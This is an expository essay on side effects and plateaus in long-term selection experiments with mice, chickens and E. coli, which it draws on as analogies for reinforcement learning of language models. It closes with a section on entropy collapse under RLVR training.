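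The High Runner and control lines did not differ significantly in total pups weaned, number of litters or average lifespan. Median lifespan was 598 days for High Runner females and about 532 for control females, but 503 days for High Runner males and 568 for control males. The one possible drawback was a longer gap between litters in the High Runner lines, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and was one of many comparisons.

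The study could have missed a moderate reduction in reproduction. Mice in the same line share ancestors, so the comparison depends mainly on differences among four selected and four control lines, not on 100 independent pairs. In first litters, High Runner pairs weaned 9.07 pups on average and control pairs 7.62, with standard errors of 0.38 and 0.80. Given those errors and only eight lines, the difference would have to exceed about 2.2 pups, or more than a quarter of a control litter, to be statistically significant. High Runner pairs weaned more pups than controls, which gives no hint of a reduction, but a reduction of the same size would not have been significant either.

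The mice also had no wheels during the study, because the researchers feared that wheels might injure the pups. High Runner mice are more active than controls even without a wheel, but much less active than when they have one. The study therefore tested whether the genetic changes reduce reproduction in ordinary cages, not whether running long distances every day does. This is a reasonable test of the breeding programme, in which mice normally have wheels for only six days, but a less demanding test of the trait, especially with unlimited food. In an earlier study, maternal care differed between High Runner and control mice when they had wheels.

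A break in selective breeding may also have helped the High Runner mice. Hillis and colleagues note that pandemic lockdowns interrupted it between generations 91 and 98, so natural selection may have had several generations to reduce a harmful side effect. Any such recovery was probably small, because so little heritable variation in running distance remained.

Comparing selected lines with controls also cannot reveal a loss that both share. At generation 22, both groups weaned an average of 10.4 pups per litter, more than either group weaned in its first litters at generation 97. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that inbreeding contributed to the decline, though the mice in their study also ate a different diet from the one breeding females usually receive. If inbreeding is responsible, the decline came from keeping both the selected and control populations small and closed.

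The mouse experiment suggests that a model in reinforcement learning may keep changing while its score is flat, so two checkpoints with the same score may behave differently. It is unclear whether merging the weights of stalled runs would restart progress. Developers should measure the side effects of training under the conditions in which people will use the model, and should not assume that a large gain has harmed something else.

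## Chickens bred for high and low body weight

The High Runner mice showed little sign of harmful side effects after almost a hundred generations of breeding, but such effects are clear in the chickens that researchers at Virginia Tech have selected for high or low body weight since 1957. Birds in the high-weight line overeat and grow fat, while some chicks in the low-weight line starve even when food is available.

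### Two lines from one flock

The founders were 15 males and 87 females from seven moderately inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock, a breed used for meat and eggs. Each generation, the researchers weigh the chicks at 56 days and breed from the heaviest birds in the high line and the lightest in the low line, avoiding matings between siblings where possible. *Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight in chickens* (Siegel and Honaker, 2025) reports 67 generations, raised one per year in the same buildings and on nearly the same feed. Realised heritability over the first four generations averaged 0.30 in males and 0.27 in females.

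Each line now has 14 fathers and 56 mothers per generation. *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* (Lillie, Honaker and colleagues, 2019) gives effective population sizes of 32.1 for the high line and 38.3 for the low line, similar to those of the High Runner mice.

The table shows average weights in grams at 56 days, from *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* (Yang, Zan and colleagues, 2020). The last row is for sublines in which selection had stopped nine generations earlier.

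| Generation | High, males | High, females | Low, males | Low, females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders (1957) | 878 | 708 | 878 | 708 |
| 41 (1998) | 1,684 | 1,374 | 241 | 175 |
| 50 (2007) | 1,811 | 1,501 | 165 | 117 |
| 53 (2010) | 1,712 | 1,381 | 134 | 114 |
| Relaxed sublines (2010) | 1,456 | 1,211 | 204 | 156 |

Other papers give somewhat different averages. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015) reports 1,412 grams in the high line and 170 grams in the low line at generation 40, compared with 797 grams in the founders. Lillie and colleagues report 1,264 grams in the high line at generation 40 and 1,506 grams at generation 55. Across all these figures, by about generation 40 the high line weighed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the founders, and the low line weighed between a fifth and a quarter as much.

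The high line was still gaining weight after generation 40, perhaps partly because of a new mutation. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* (Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) reports that a stretch of chromosome 1 lost its variation in the high line between generations 40 and 50, too suddenly to be explained by a gene version that had been present from the start.

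Published dates for the low line's plateau range from about generation 25 to about generation 35. Lillie and colleagues report an average weight of 142 grams at the plateau, which they attribute to some birds eating too little and to hens being unable to begin laying until they weigh about 1,000 grams. However, low-line males lost almost half their weight between generations 41 and 53. A poor year may explain part of the drop after 2007, because the high line lost weight too. But between 1998 and 2007, the low line shrank while the high line gained weight. The low line's decline may therefore have slowed rather than stopped.

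### What selection did to appetite

A chick's weight at eight weeks depends heavily on how much it eats, and selection changed appetite in both lines. *Proviral integrations and expression of endogenous Avian leucosis virus* (Ka, Kerje and colleagues, 2009) describes high-line birds as compulsive eaters that accumulate fat. The researchers let these birds eat freely until they weigh them at eight weeks, then ration their feed to prevent illness from obesity. Low-line birds are lean and have little appetite. Between 2 and 20 per cent of them die in the first weeks after hatching because they never start to eat.

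*Genetic analyses of Bantam and selected low-weight White Plymouth Rock chickens* (Dunnington and Siegel, 1991) reports that after 31 generations of selection, about 8 per cent of chicks in the low-weight line died, most of them in the first week. Some of the surviving hens ate enough to stay alive but not enough to mature sexually.

Dunnington and Siegel also compared the low line with Bantams of the same breed, which earlier breeders had selected for small adult size. The Bantams weighed less than low-line birds at hatching and as adults, but more between two and ten weeks of age. Fewer than 2 per cent of Bantam chicks died, so small size does not in itself stop a chick from eating. The low line's poor appetite seems to come from selection for low weight at eight weeks, since eating little keeps a bird light at that age. Mortality was also below 2 per cent in crosses between the two flocks,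 which suggests that the harmful gene versions in the low line are largely recessive.

Researchers have looked for the cause in the brain. Ka and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to the hypothalamus, which helps control appetite, suggested that the nervous system plays a role. Many genes differed slightly in activity between brain tissue from the two lines. The largest differences were in sequences that an ancient virus had left in the chicken genome, some of which were up to 31 times more active in the low line.

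To find out whether these viral sequences affected growth, Ka and colleagues studied birds from the ninth generation of a cross between the lines. Higher viral activity went with lower weight in females but not in males. Nine generations of recombination should have separated the viral sequences from all but the nearest genes, so either the sequences slow growth themselves or they lie very close to genes that do. In the second case, the viral sequences, which are the most conspicuous molecular difference between the lines, may have spread only because of their position on the chromosome.

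### Which side effects are well measured

The evidence is best for reproduction, which the researchers began to record early. *Correlated responses and parameter changes in a bidirectional selection experiment* (1965), a thesis on the first seven generations, covers egg weight, egg production and age at first egg. Jambui (2016), in *Selection for body weight in chickens*, extends the record to generation 54. Hens in both lines began to lay later, especially in the low line, and produced fewer normal eggs.

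A single genetic correlation between weight and fertility can't explain why fertility fell in both lines, because it would have moved fertility in opposite directions. Inbreeding could reduce fertility in both, since their effective population sizes imply an inbreeding coefficient above 0.5 by generation 54. But according to Jambui, the relaxed sublines reproduced better than the selected lines, although they came from the same inbred birds and had even fewer parents per generation. Selection must therefore have caused part of the decline, probably by making the birds too heavy or too light.

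It is less certain that selection caused the hormonal and immune changes. Ka and colleagues list both among the differences between the lines, but the experiment has only one high line and one low line, so drift could have caused some of these differences. Dunnington and Siegel tested one immune trait by injecting birds with sheep red blood cells. Low-line males produced about as much antibody as Bantams, which suggests that selection for low weight had not weakened this response much, although the test did not include the high line. Drift is much less likely to explain the changes in appetite, because they went in opposite directions in the two lines and directly affect body weight, the selected trait.

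Some traits barely changed, including the difference in weight between the sexes. In the founding flock, females weighed 81 per cent as much as males at eight weeks. Over 67 generations, the gap narrowed in the high line and did not change significantly in the low line. Siegel and Honaker cite estimates from other flocks that put the heritability of this difference at only 0.04 to 0.08. A trait with so little additive genetic variance should change slowly, even under strong selection on weight.

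### Why selection on one trait tolerates harmful genes

In nature, a version of a gene spreads only if the birds that carry it leave more offspring overall. In the Virginia lines, whether a bird becomes a parent depends almost entirely on its weight at eight weeks. As Pettersson and colleagues point out, a version that shifts weight in the right direction can therefore spread even if it has severe drawbacks. The researchers who breed the birds also try to limit how many chicks come from any one family, so a hen that lays half as many eggs as her sister may contribute just as much to the next generation.

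Sheng and colleagues estimate that, across the 16 chromosome regions they linked to weight, each copy of the high line's version adds an average of about 17 grams, or 0.14 of the founders' standard deviation of 120 grams. Choosing 14 of 100 males and 56 of 100 females gives an average selection intensity of about 1.1. By Walsh's rule, such a gene version has an advantage of 1.1 × 0.14, or about 15 per cent per generation, so it could spread despite causing harm of up to roughly that size.

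If each copy also made a chick 10 per cent less likely to survive to eight weeks, the version would still spread, at about 5 per cent per generation. If the researchers then stopped selecting for weight, it would decline by about 10 per cent per generation.

Good care further reduces the harm from selection. Dunnington and Siegel argue that artificial selection succeeds largely because breeders protect animals from hunger, cold and disease, and can ration feed when a bird's appetite threatens its fertility. Such care could not remove the limit that the low-weight line reached, because breeders can't easily make a chick eat.

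### Consequences of size and accidents of breeding

Some side effects come from the particular breeding programme rather than the selected trait. In *Studies in Quantitative Inheritance and Their Implications for Animal Breeding*, a thesis that reprints a 1979 review of growth experiments in laboratory animals, Roberts distinguishes the effects of being large from accidents such as drift, inbreeding and the chance linkage of neighbouring genes. Replicate lines with the same population size do not rule out inbreeding as the cause, because they all become inbred at the same rate. Roberts therefore gives more weight to side effects that recur in different laboratories with different founding populations.

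By that standard, fatness is a regular consequence of selecting mice for rapid growth. Roberts suggests that appetite is the cause. A young mouse that eats more grows faster, so selection at an early age favours large appetites. When the growth of muscle and other lean tissue slows, the mouse keeps eating, and the surplus becomes fat. Hull selected separate lines of mice for weight at three, four and a half, and six weeks of age. Hull expected early selection to favour lean growth, but at six weeks the line selected at three weeks was by far the fattest.

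Fatness can in turn make a mouse sterile. Roberts hesitates to call this a direct genetic effect, since a mouse with the same genes will breed normally if a restricted diet keeps it slim. He calls such effects "pleiotropy once removed". The genes increase appetite, the larger appetite causes obesity when food is unlimited, and obesity reduces fertility.

Other losses of fertility are accidental. When Roberts crossed four lines of large mice, the crossbred mothers were no smaller than mothers from the original lines, but their litters were 50 per cent bigger. Their large size therefore did not prevent good reproduction, and inbreeding within each line had probably caused much of the loss.

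The conditions of selection also affect which side effects appear. In two experiments that Roberts reviews, mice selected for growth on a restricted or poor diet stayed leaner than mice selected on a full diet, even when both groups ate the full diet. *Growth efficiency and body composition of mice selected for postweaning weight gain* estimates the genetic correlation between growth on full and restricted feeding at only 0.28. The breeder measures weight gain in both cases, but selection acts on largely different genes. With unlimited food, many of the selected genes increase appetite. On a fixed ration, a larger appetite helps little, and mice gain more by using their food more efficiently.

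The change in appetite is closely tied to the selected trait, because eating more or less is one of the main ways to change weight. Obesity in the high line results from this change but depends on how much food the birds get. The viral sequences may have been carried along only because they are linked to selected genes. The loss of fertility probably comes from a combination of too much or too little food, direct effects of the selected genes, and inbreeding.

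### When selection stopped

At generation 44, the researchers founded a relaxed subline from each line, in which they stopped selecting for weight. In each generation, they inseminated 30 females with pooled semen from 10 males, regardless of weight. After nine generations, males in the relaxed high line weighed 256 grams less than males in the selected high line. This gap was 31 per cent of the selected males' total gain since 1957. The corresponding figure for females was 25 per cent.

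Measured in grams, the low line recovered less than the high line, but the two recovered similar shares of their total change on a logarithmic scale, which compares proportions. Relaxed low-line males weighed 70 grams more than selected males, which was 9 per cent of the total loss since 1957, and the figure for females was 7 per cent. However, 70 grams is more than half the weight of a 134-gram bird. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between relaxed and selected birds was between 17 and 24 per cent of the total change in both lines and both sexes.

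These figures may overstate the recovery, because weights in the selected lines could also have changed after the split. Relaxed low-line males weighed 204 grams, less than the line's males had weighed at generation 41, so the relaxed low line may have only stopped shrinking while the selected line continued to shrink. The evidence of recovery is better for the high line, where relaxed birds of both sexes weighed well below the generation 41 average.

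Yang and colleagues searched the relaxed lines for purging, the removal of harmful gene versions by natural selection. They looked for chromosome segments where the relaxed line had diverged from all the sampled generations of its selected line, and found five in the low line and six in the high line.

The best example is a segment of chromosome 6 in the low line. Under continued selection, one version of the segment rose from 77 per cent of copies at generation 41 to 98 per cent at generation 53, but it had fallen to 16 per cent in the relaxed line. Among 2,667 birds from a cross of the two lines, those with two copies of this version weighed less. The segment contains a gene that may help animals taste sour food and so could plausibly affect appetite, though Yang and colleagues have not shown that this gene is responsible.

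With 10 males and 30 females per generation, drift would typically change a frequency of 77 per cent by about 16 percentage points over nine generations. The fall of 61 points is much larger, although it was among the strongest signals in a search of the whole genome. Yang and colleagues accept that drift may explain some of the other segments. Only three of the 11 segments contained versions with a significant effect on weight. Together, markers in all 11 accounted for 3.4 per cent of the variation in weight in the cross.

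Pettersson and colleagues found that, across the whole genome, the relaxed low line had diverged more from its selected line than the relaxed high line had from its own, but they found only weak evidence of purging at individual genes. Most of the genetic change after selection stopped may therefore have consisted of small changes in many genes. Both relaxed lines also lost variation faster than the selected lines, which Pettersson and colleagues attribute to purging. Drift may have contributed, because the relaxed lines had only 40 parents per generation, compared with 70 in the selected lines.

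An incomplete return is to be expected, partly because nine generations is a short time and partly because the high and low lines had become fixed for different gene versions in about 100 chromosome regions by generation 40. These regions no longer varied within either line, so natural selection could not change them. Sheng and colleagues estimate that 16 of them account for about 540 of the 1,242 grams separating the lines at generation 40. Under a stricter statistical test, only eight regions remain, accounting for about 250 grams. By either estimate, a substantial part of the response could not reverse.

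### Commercial broilers

Commercial breeders of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, have also selected for rapid growth, but later added health and fertility to their goals. Hill describes statistical methods that predict an animal's genetic merit for many traits at once, so breeders can, for example, reject a fast-growing bird whose relatives have poor fertility.

Even with these broader goals, breeders still need to limit feed. Siegel and Honaker report that breeding companies supply feeding programmes to keep the parents of commercial broilers at target weights, because overeating can damage their hearts, skeletons and metabolism. The broader goals may still have helped. To measure their benefit, breeders would need to compare today's broilers with a line from the same stock selected for growth alone. The experiment that culled the least fertile flies made a similar comparison.

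*Genotype by feeding regimen interactions in growth selected chickens* provides more direct evidence for controlling feed. Mildly restricting the feed of a commercial broiler parent line from 7 to 27 days of age reduced several harmful side effects of breeding for weight. The restricted birds had less fat, a stronger antibody response and better survival than birds that ate freely, yet weighed about the same by 56 days.

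Roberts recommends this approach because breeding to avoid every side effect would greatly slow the gain in growth. In the flies, though, culling to prevent one serious side effect hardly slowed the response to selection.

If reinforcement learning behaves like the Virginia experiment, the largest side effects should be in behaviour that contributes to the rewarded behaviour, as appetite contributes to body weight. Further training without the original reward should only partly reverse these changes.

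## Bacteria grown for tens of thousands of generations

The biologist Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment in 1988 by growing *E. coli* in twelve flasks. No breeder chooses among the cells, so the selected trait is fitness itself. This means a fitness cost cannot hold back the response to selection the way it may have in the low-weight chickens.

### Twelve flasks

Each flask contains 10 millilitres of liquid with a little glucose, the only food there that the original bacteria could use. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of the culture to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them years later. If a population becomes contaminated, they restart it from an earlier sample, much as developers return to a checkpoint. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment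 resumed at Michigan State University in September 2025, at generation 82,000, after three years in Texas.

Lenski's experiment started with almost no genetic variation, whereas breeders start with a varied population. The twelve populations descend from a single strain and at first differed only in one harmless marker mutation. The cells reproduce by dividing and do not exchange genes, so selection depends on new mutations. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) gives a rate of about one mutation per thousand cell divisions and says each population grows from 5 million to 500 million cells a day. Each flask therefore produces roughly half a million new mutations a day, although the next transfer discards most of them.

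To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and let the two compete in the usual conditions. Fitness, w, is the ratio of their growth rates. If w is 1.7, the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times while the reference strain doubles once.

### Gains that slow without levelling off

During the first 2,000 generations, useful mutations had large effects and fitness rose in steps, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). Progress then slowed. A slowing curve may be approaching a ceiling, or it may keep rising ever more slowly. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared a formula of each kind in 2013, using data from 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, give the fitted versions, in which t is the number of generations:

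Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

In the hyperbola, the fraction t/(t + 4,431) approaches 1 as t grows, so fitness can never exceed 1.70. The power law has no ceiling, and once t is large, each doubling of the number of generations multiplies fitness by about 2^0.095, or 1.07.

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
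| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Under the power law, a population at generation 10,000 needs another 10,000 generations, or about four years, to become 7 per cent fitter. At generation 50,000, the same improvement takes another 50,000 generations, or about 21 years. Growth must have some physical limit, but the power law rises so slowly that the limit hardly matters in practice. Wiser and colleagues extended the curve millions of generations ahead, and the predicted growth rates were still within the range that some bacteria reach in ideal conditions.

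The power law and the hyperbola are close together for most of the record, so a better fit to past data is only modest evidence for the power law. Its predictions are stronger evidence. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola consistently underestimated it.

Lenski and colleagues then tested the formulas on new data from more than 1,100 competitions with nine populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They left out three populations in which the usual fitness test no longer worked. All nine had continued to improve. Fitness rose by an average of 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law and 1.3 per cent by the hyperbola. The difference between the measured gain and the power law's prediction was only marginally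 significant.

The apparent lack of a ceiling could come from how researchers measure fitness. The evolved bacteria produce less biomass from the same amount of glucose than their ancestors. In a mixed flask, this reduces the ancestral strain's growth, which can raise the ratio of growth rates even if the evolved bacteria have stopped improving. Fink and Manhart (2026) therefore reanalysed the 50,000-generation data in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, using the difference in growth per day as well as the ratio.

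The power law fitted slightly better on both measures. For the ratio, it explained 70.1 per cent of the variation, compared with 68.2 per cent for the hyperbola. The choice of measure had more effect on comparisons between populations, changing their ranking at almost every time point. The team froze samples from generation 80,000 in August 2024. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations*, an announcement from that month, leaves their fitness to future experiments.

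Gains this slow can look like a plateau. Between generations 50,000 and 51,000, the power law predicts an increase of 0.2 per cent, far too small to detect in a few competitions. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) reports no significant change in fitness after 1,000 generations in the experiment's usual conditions, but bacteria grown for 1,000 generations with limited nitrogen became 56 per cent fitter in that environment. As with fertiliser in the Illinois maize, a change of conditions made new improvements available to selection.

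### Fewer useful mutations

Wiser and colleagues showed that two processes together can produce a power law. One is competition between useful mutations. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so two useful mutations in different cells cannot combine, and the descendants of one cell eventually displace those of the other. The second is diminishing returns, in which a useful mutation adds less to the fitness of a cell that is already fit.

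The shape of the curve does not prove this explanation. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several models with the record and found that a slowing curve alone was barely enough to tell them apart. Even models without direct interactions between mutations could produce a slowing curve.

More direct evidence comes from Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*. They inserted pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria, then let the resulting mutants compete. The share of insertions that raised fitness by more than 3 per cent fell from 0.9 per cent in the ancestors to 0.5 per cent in bacteria from generation 50,000, so large improvements had become rarer but were still possible. Some mutations that would once have been harmful had become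 useful because other mutations had changed their effects. Most insertions disable a gene, so these figures may miss subtler improvements.

The populations also differ in how much they can still improve. Ara+1 had the lowest fitness of the nine at generation 40,000, so it should have gained the most afterwards if diminishing returns depended only on fitness. Instead, it gained the least, 2.5 per cent by generation 60,000, while another population gained 7.6 per cent. Lenski and colleagues suggest that Ara+1's earlier mutations had left it with fewer ways to improve.

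Another population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which the others still cannot do and neither formula could have predicted. Lenski included citrate in the flasks to help the bacteria obtain iron. After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one flask began to feed on it, and the liquid became visibly cloudier, as MSU Today's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) recounts.

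### Trade-offs and neglect

The bacteria have lived on little but glucose since 1988, and some have become worse at using other foods. One possible cause is a trade-off (antagonistic pleiotropy), in which a mutation that improves growth on glucose also reduces growth on another food. The other is neglect (mutation accumulation), in which mutations damage genes that the bacteria do not need in the flask. These mutations build up because cells that carry them grow as well as the others, so selection does not remove them.

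A recent example of neglect involves arabinose, a sugar absent from the flasks but which six of the populations could originally use. Alexa Morton, then the laboratory's manager, described in *Ara+3* (2024) how one of the six was losing this ability. At generation 80,000, about one colony in a hundred had the colour that indicates the loss. At generation 80,500 about half did, and 267 generations later all 54 colonies on a test plate did. The mutation responsible does not affect growth in the flask. It probably spread because it was in a cell that also had a useful mutation, a process called hitchhiking.

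The two causes should produce different patterns. Trade-offs should cause most of their losses early, while useful mutations are spreading fastest. Many of these losses should also be shared across populations, since the populations often improve through changes in the same genes. Losses from neglect should build up more steadily, affect different abilities in different populations, and happen faster where mutations are more common.

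Defects in DNA repair have raised the mutation rates of six of the twelve populations about a hundredfold, but these "mutators" are only a few per cent fitter than the others. Mutators should therefore lose far more than ordinary populations if neglect causes most losses, but the difference should be small if trade-offs do.

Cooper and Lenski made this comparison in 2000, testing the bacteria on 95 foods over the first 20,000 generations. They used commercial plates in which a dye reacts when cells respire. Many abilities had declined, mostly early, and often the same ones in several populations. Mutators had lost slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were mainly responsible.

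Harmless mutations become established in a population at the same rate as they arise in a single cell, which is about one per thousand generations when DNA repair works normally. A population with normal repair would have collected about two by generation 2,000 and 20 by generation 20,000. Because the bacteria have more than 4,000 genes, so few mutations would rarely damage the same ability in several populations.

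Growth at extreme temperatures also pointed to trade-offs. All the populations became worse at growing above 40°C and below 20°C. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) found that this decline was no greater in mutators.

### What direct measurements of growth changed

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test and again found widespread losses. But the test also showed a decline on glucose, on which the bacteria had clearly improved, and no gain on citrate in the population that had evolved the ability to use it. The evolved cells apparently reacted less with the dye, whatever they were eating.

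Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in shaken cultures more like the flasks. They mostly chose foods on which the earlier study had found shared losses, which should have made losses easier to find. The table counts every case where bacteria from one population grew faster or slower on one food than their ancestors did, however small the difference.

| Generation and type | Faster | Slower | Share slower |
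|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, ordinary | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000, mutators | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000, ordinary | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000, mutators | 39 | 115 | 75% |

At generation 20,000, gains outnumbered losses in both groups. Many mutations that helped on glucose evidently helped on other foods too. By generation 50,000, more populations had become mutators, and their losses were the only reason that losses outnumbered gains overall. Ordinary populations still had more gains than losses after more than 20 years on glucose.

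The damage in the mutators also seemed to come from many small faults. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, and a lower temperature can partly compensate. When Leiby and Marx cooled the cultures from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators from generation 50,000 regained some growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had completely lost the ability to use a food. The ordinary bacteria did so in 6 of 23 cases. Mutators from generation 20,000 were not sensitive to heat in this way, so the repair defect itself did not cause the sensitivity.

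Trade-offs still explain some losses. All twelve populations lost the ability to use ribose early, and many became worse at using maltose. Cooper, writing after the new results, accepted that growth was a more reliable guide to fitness than the dye test, but still attributed the early shared losses to trade-offs. Leiby and Marx point out that trade-offs can also appear late or in only some populations, since different populations may improve through different mutations. To be certain what caused any one loss, researchers would have to put single mutations into the ancestor and measure their effects.

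### Which unused abilities survive

Bacteria may keep an ability they no longer use if they still use some of the same genes for something else. Grant found in *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits* that the populations could still grow without oxygen after 50,000 generations in aerated flasks, and that some had improved at it. Grant attributes this to long-standing links between growth with and without oxygen.

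Occasional use may also protect an ability. Two of the seven mutator samples from generation 50,000 escaped the general decline. One came from a population that had become a mutator late. The other came from a group of cells that feed on the remains of dead neighbours, and so still encounter a variety of foods. The second sample is only one case, but it is what we would expect if the decline came from neglect, because selection removes mutations that damage an ability still in use.

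A food's similarity to glucose did not reliably predict whether the bacteria would get worse at growing on it. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (2016) describes the usual expectation that similar tasks interfere with each other less. Leiby and Marx tested a related idea, using a model of the cell's chemistry to estimate how differently the cell processes glucose and each of the other foods. The difference did not predict gains or losses, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

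In reinforcement learning, losses from trade-offs should appear while the score is rising fastest. If updates disturb unused abilities as mutations do, losses from neglect should grow with the length of the run. Also training on the affected task should prevent losses from neglect more easily than losses from trade-offs, because preventing a trade-off may mean giving up part of the gain.

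## Entropy collapse in language models under reinforcement learning

A selection line can stop responding because it runs out of useful genetic variation. Entropy collapse can stop a language model from improving in a similar way. As the policy concentrates probability on fewer tokens, more groups of rollouts earn identical rewards and provide no learning signal.

### How the learning signal disappears

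Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how quickly the signal fades when every reward is either 0 or 1. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples, and RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If each rollout succeeds with probability p and a group contains g rollouts, the expected variance of reward within the group is

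p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

The table gives this variance for groups of eight, along with the share of groups in which all eight rollouts earn the same reward.

| Chance of success | Expected variance | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.083 | 0.07 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 85% |

The groups with no signal contain only correct answers when the success rate is 95 per cent, and only wrong answers when it is 2 per cent.

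The variance somewhat overstates the loss of training signal in GRPO, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so a group with a single wrong answer still produces a full-sized update. As the success rate rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the variance falls by about four-fifths, but the share of groups that provide a training signal falls by only two-thirds, from 99 to 34 per cent.

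Larger groups help, as the fly experiments suggested, but they are not enough for a policy that hardly ever succeeds. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 72 per cent of groups of 16 still provide no signal.

Geneticists use almost the same expression, in which a gene version with frequency p contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p). In Robertson's calculation, drift leaves (2N − 1)/2N of that variance each generation, and the losses compound in a breeding line. In reinforcement learning, most of the lost variance does not carry over from one group of rollouts to the next, because the policy generates each group and changes only slightly in between.

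Agreement within a group of rollouts can mean that the model has mastered the problem, and eight correct answers can still use eight different methods. But a policy with very little entropy gives the same answer to a problem every time. If that answer is wrong, the policy keeps repeating it, because no rollout contains a better one to reinforce.

### Trading entropy for reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a simple law that links a model's score to its entropy:

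R = −a e^H + b

R is the score on test problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain.

Under this law, a policy that starts with entropy H₀ can gain at most a(e^H₀ − 1), which it reaches when its entropy falls to zero. Robertson's limit for selection lines is similar in that the total response depends on the line's initial variation.

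Later experiments suggest that the law describes runs in which nobody intervenes, and that models can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. In an ordinary run, entropy collapsed and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems levelled off early. In another run, they added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run.

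Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that entropy did not reliably indicate which model would score best. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. In the larger model, this somewhat narrowed the range of problems it could solve given many attempts, but barely reduced its accuracy on a single attempt. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the GTPO model solved 71.0 per cent on a single attempt, compared with 71.8 per cent for GRPO. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 89.6 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent for GRPO.

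Part of the link between entropy and accuracy is a matter of bookkeeping, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. For a policy with accuracy ρ, the entropy of complete answers is

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋

H₊ is the entropy among correct answers, and H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones. The term h(ρ), the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, is at most 0.69 nats. In the experiments, H₋ was usually several times larger than H₊, since there are more ways to be wrong than right.

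Suppose, for illustration, that H₊ stays at 50 nats and H₋ at 150. If accuracy rises from 30 to 70 per cent, total entropy falls from about 121 nats to about 81. The policy loses a third of its entropy, but its correct answers remain exactly as varied as before. Entropy would fall almost linearly as accuracy rose.

Tan and Hong (2025) offer another derivation in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. They show that, along a natural-gradient path, a policy's remaining shortfall depends only on its current and target accuracy. However, their theory assumes a KL penalty, which Cui and colleagues did not use.

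Making correct answers more likely does not explain why pass@k sometimes falls, because that alone would let repeated attempts solve at least as many problems as before. Pass@k can fall only if correct answers to some problems become less likely.

### Two tests of the covariance relation

For the simplified policy described earlier, a small step changes entropy by −η Cov(log p, A), so entropy falls when more likely answers have higher advantages. Two tests of this relation in language models seem to disagree.

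Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance and the change in entropy throughout training in five set-ups. They tested the formulas for both ordinary and natural gradients, and the correlations were generally weak. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps and they used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight.

Yu and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, drawn from 11 runs. Entropy usually falls during training, so always guessing a fall might also score well, and the accuracy of the predicted sizes is better evidence. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97, and the typical error was about 13 per cent.

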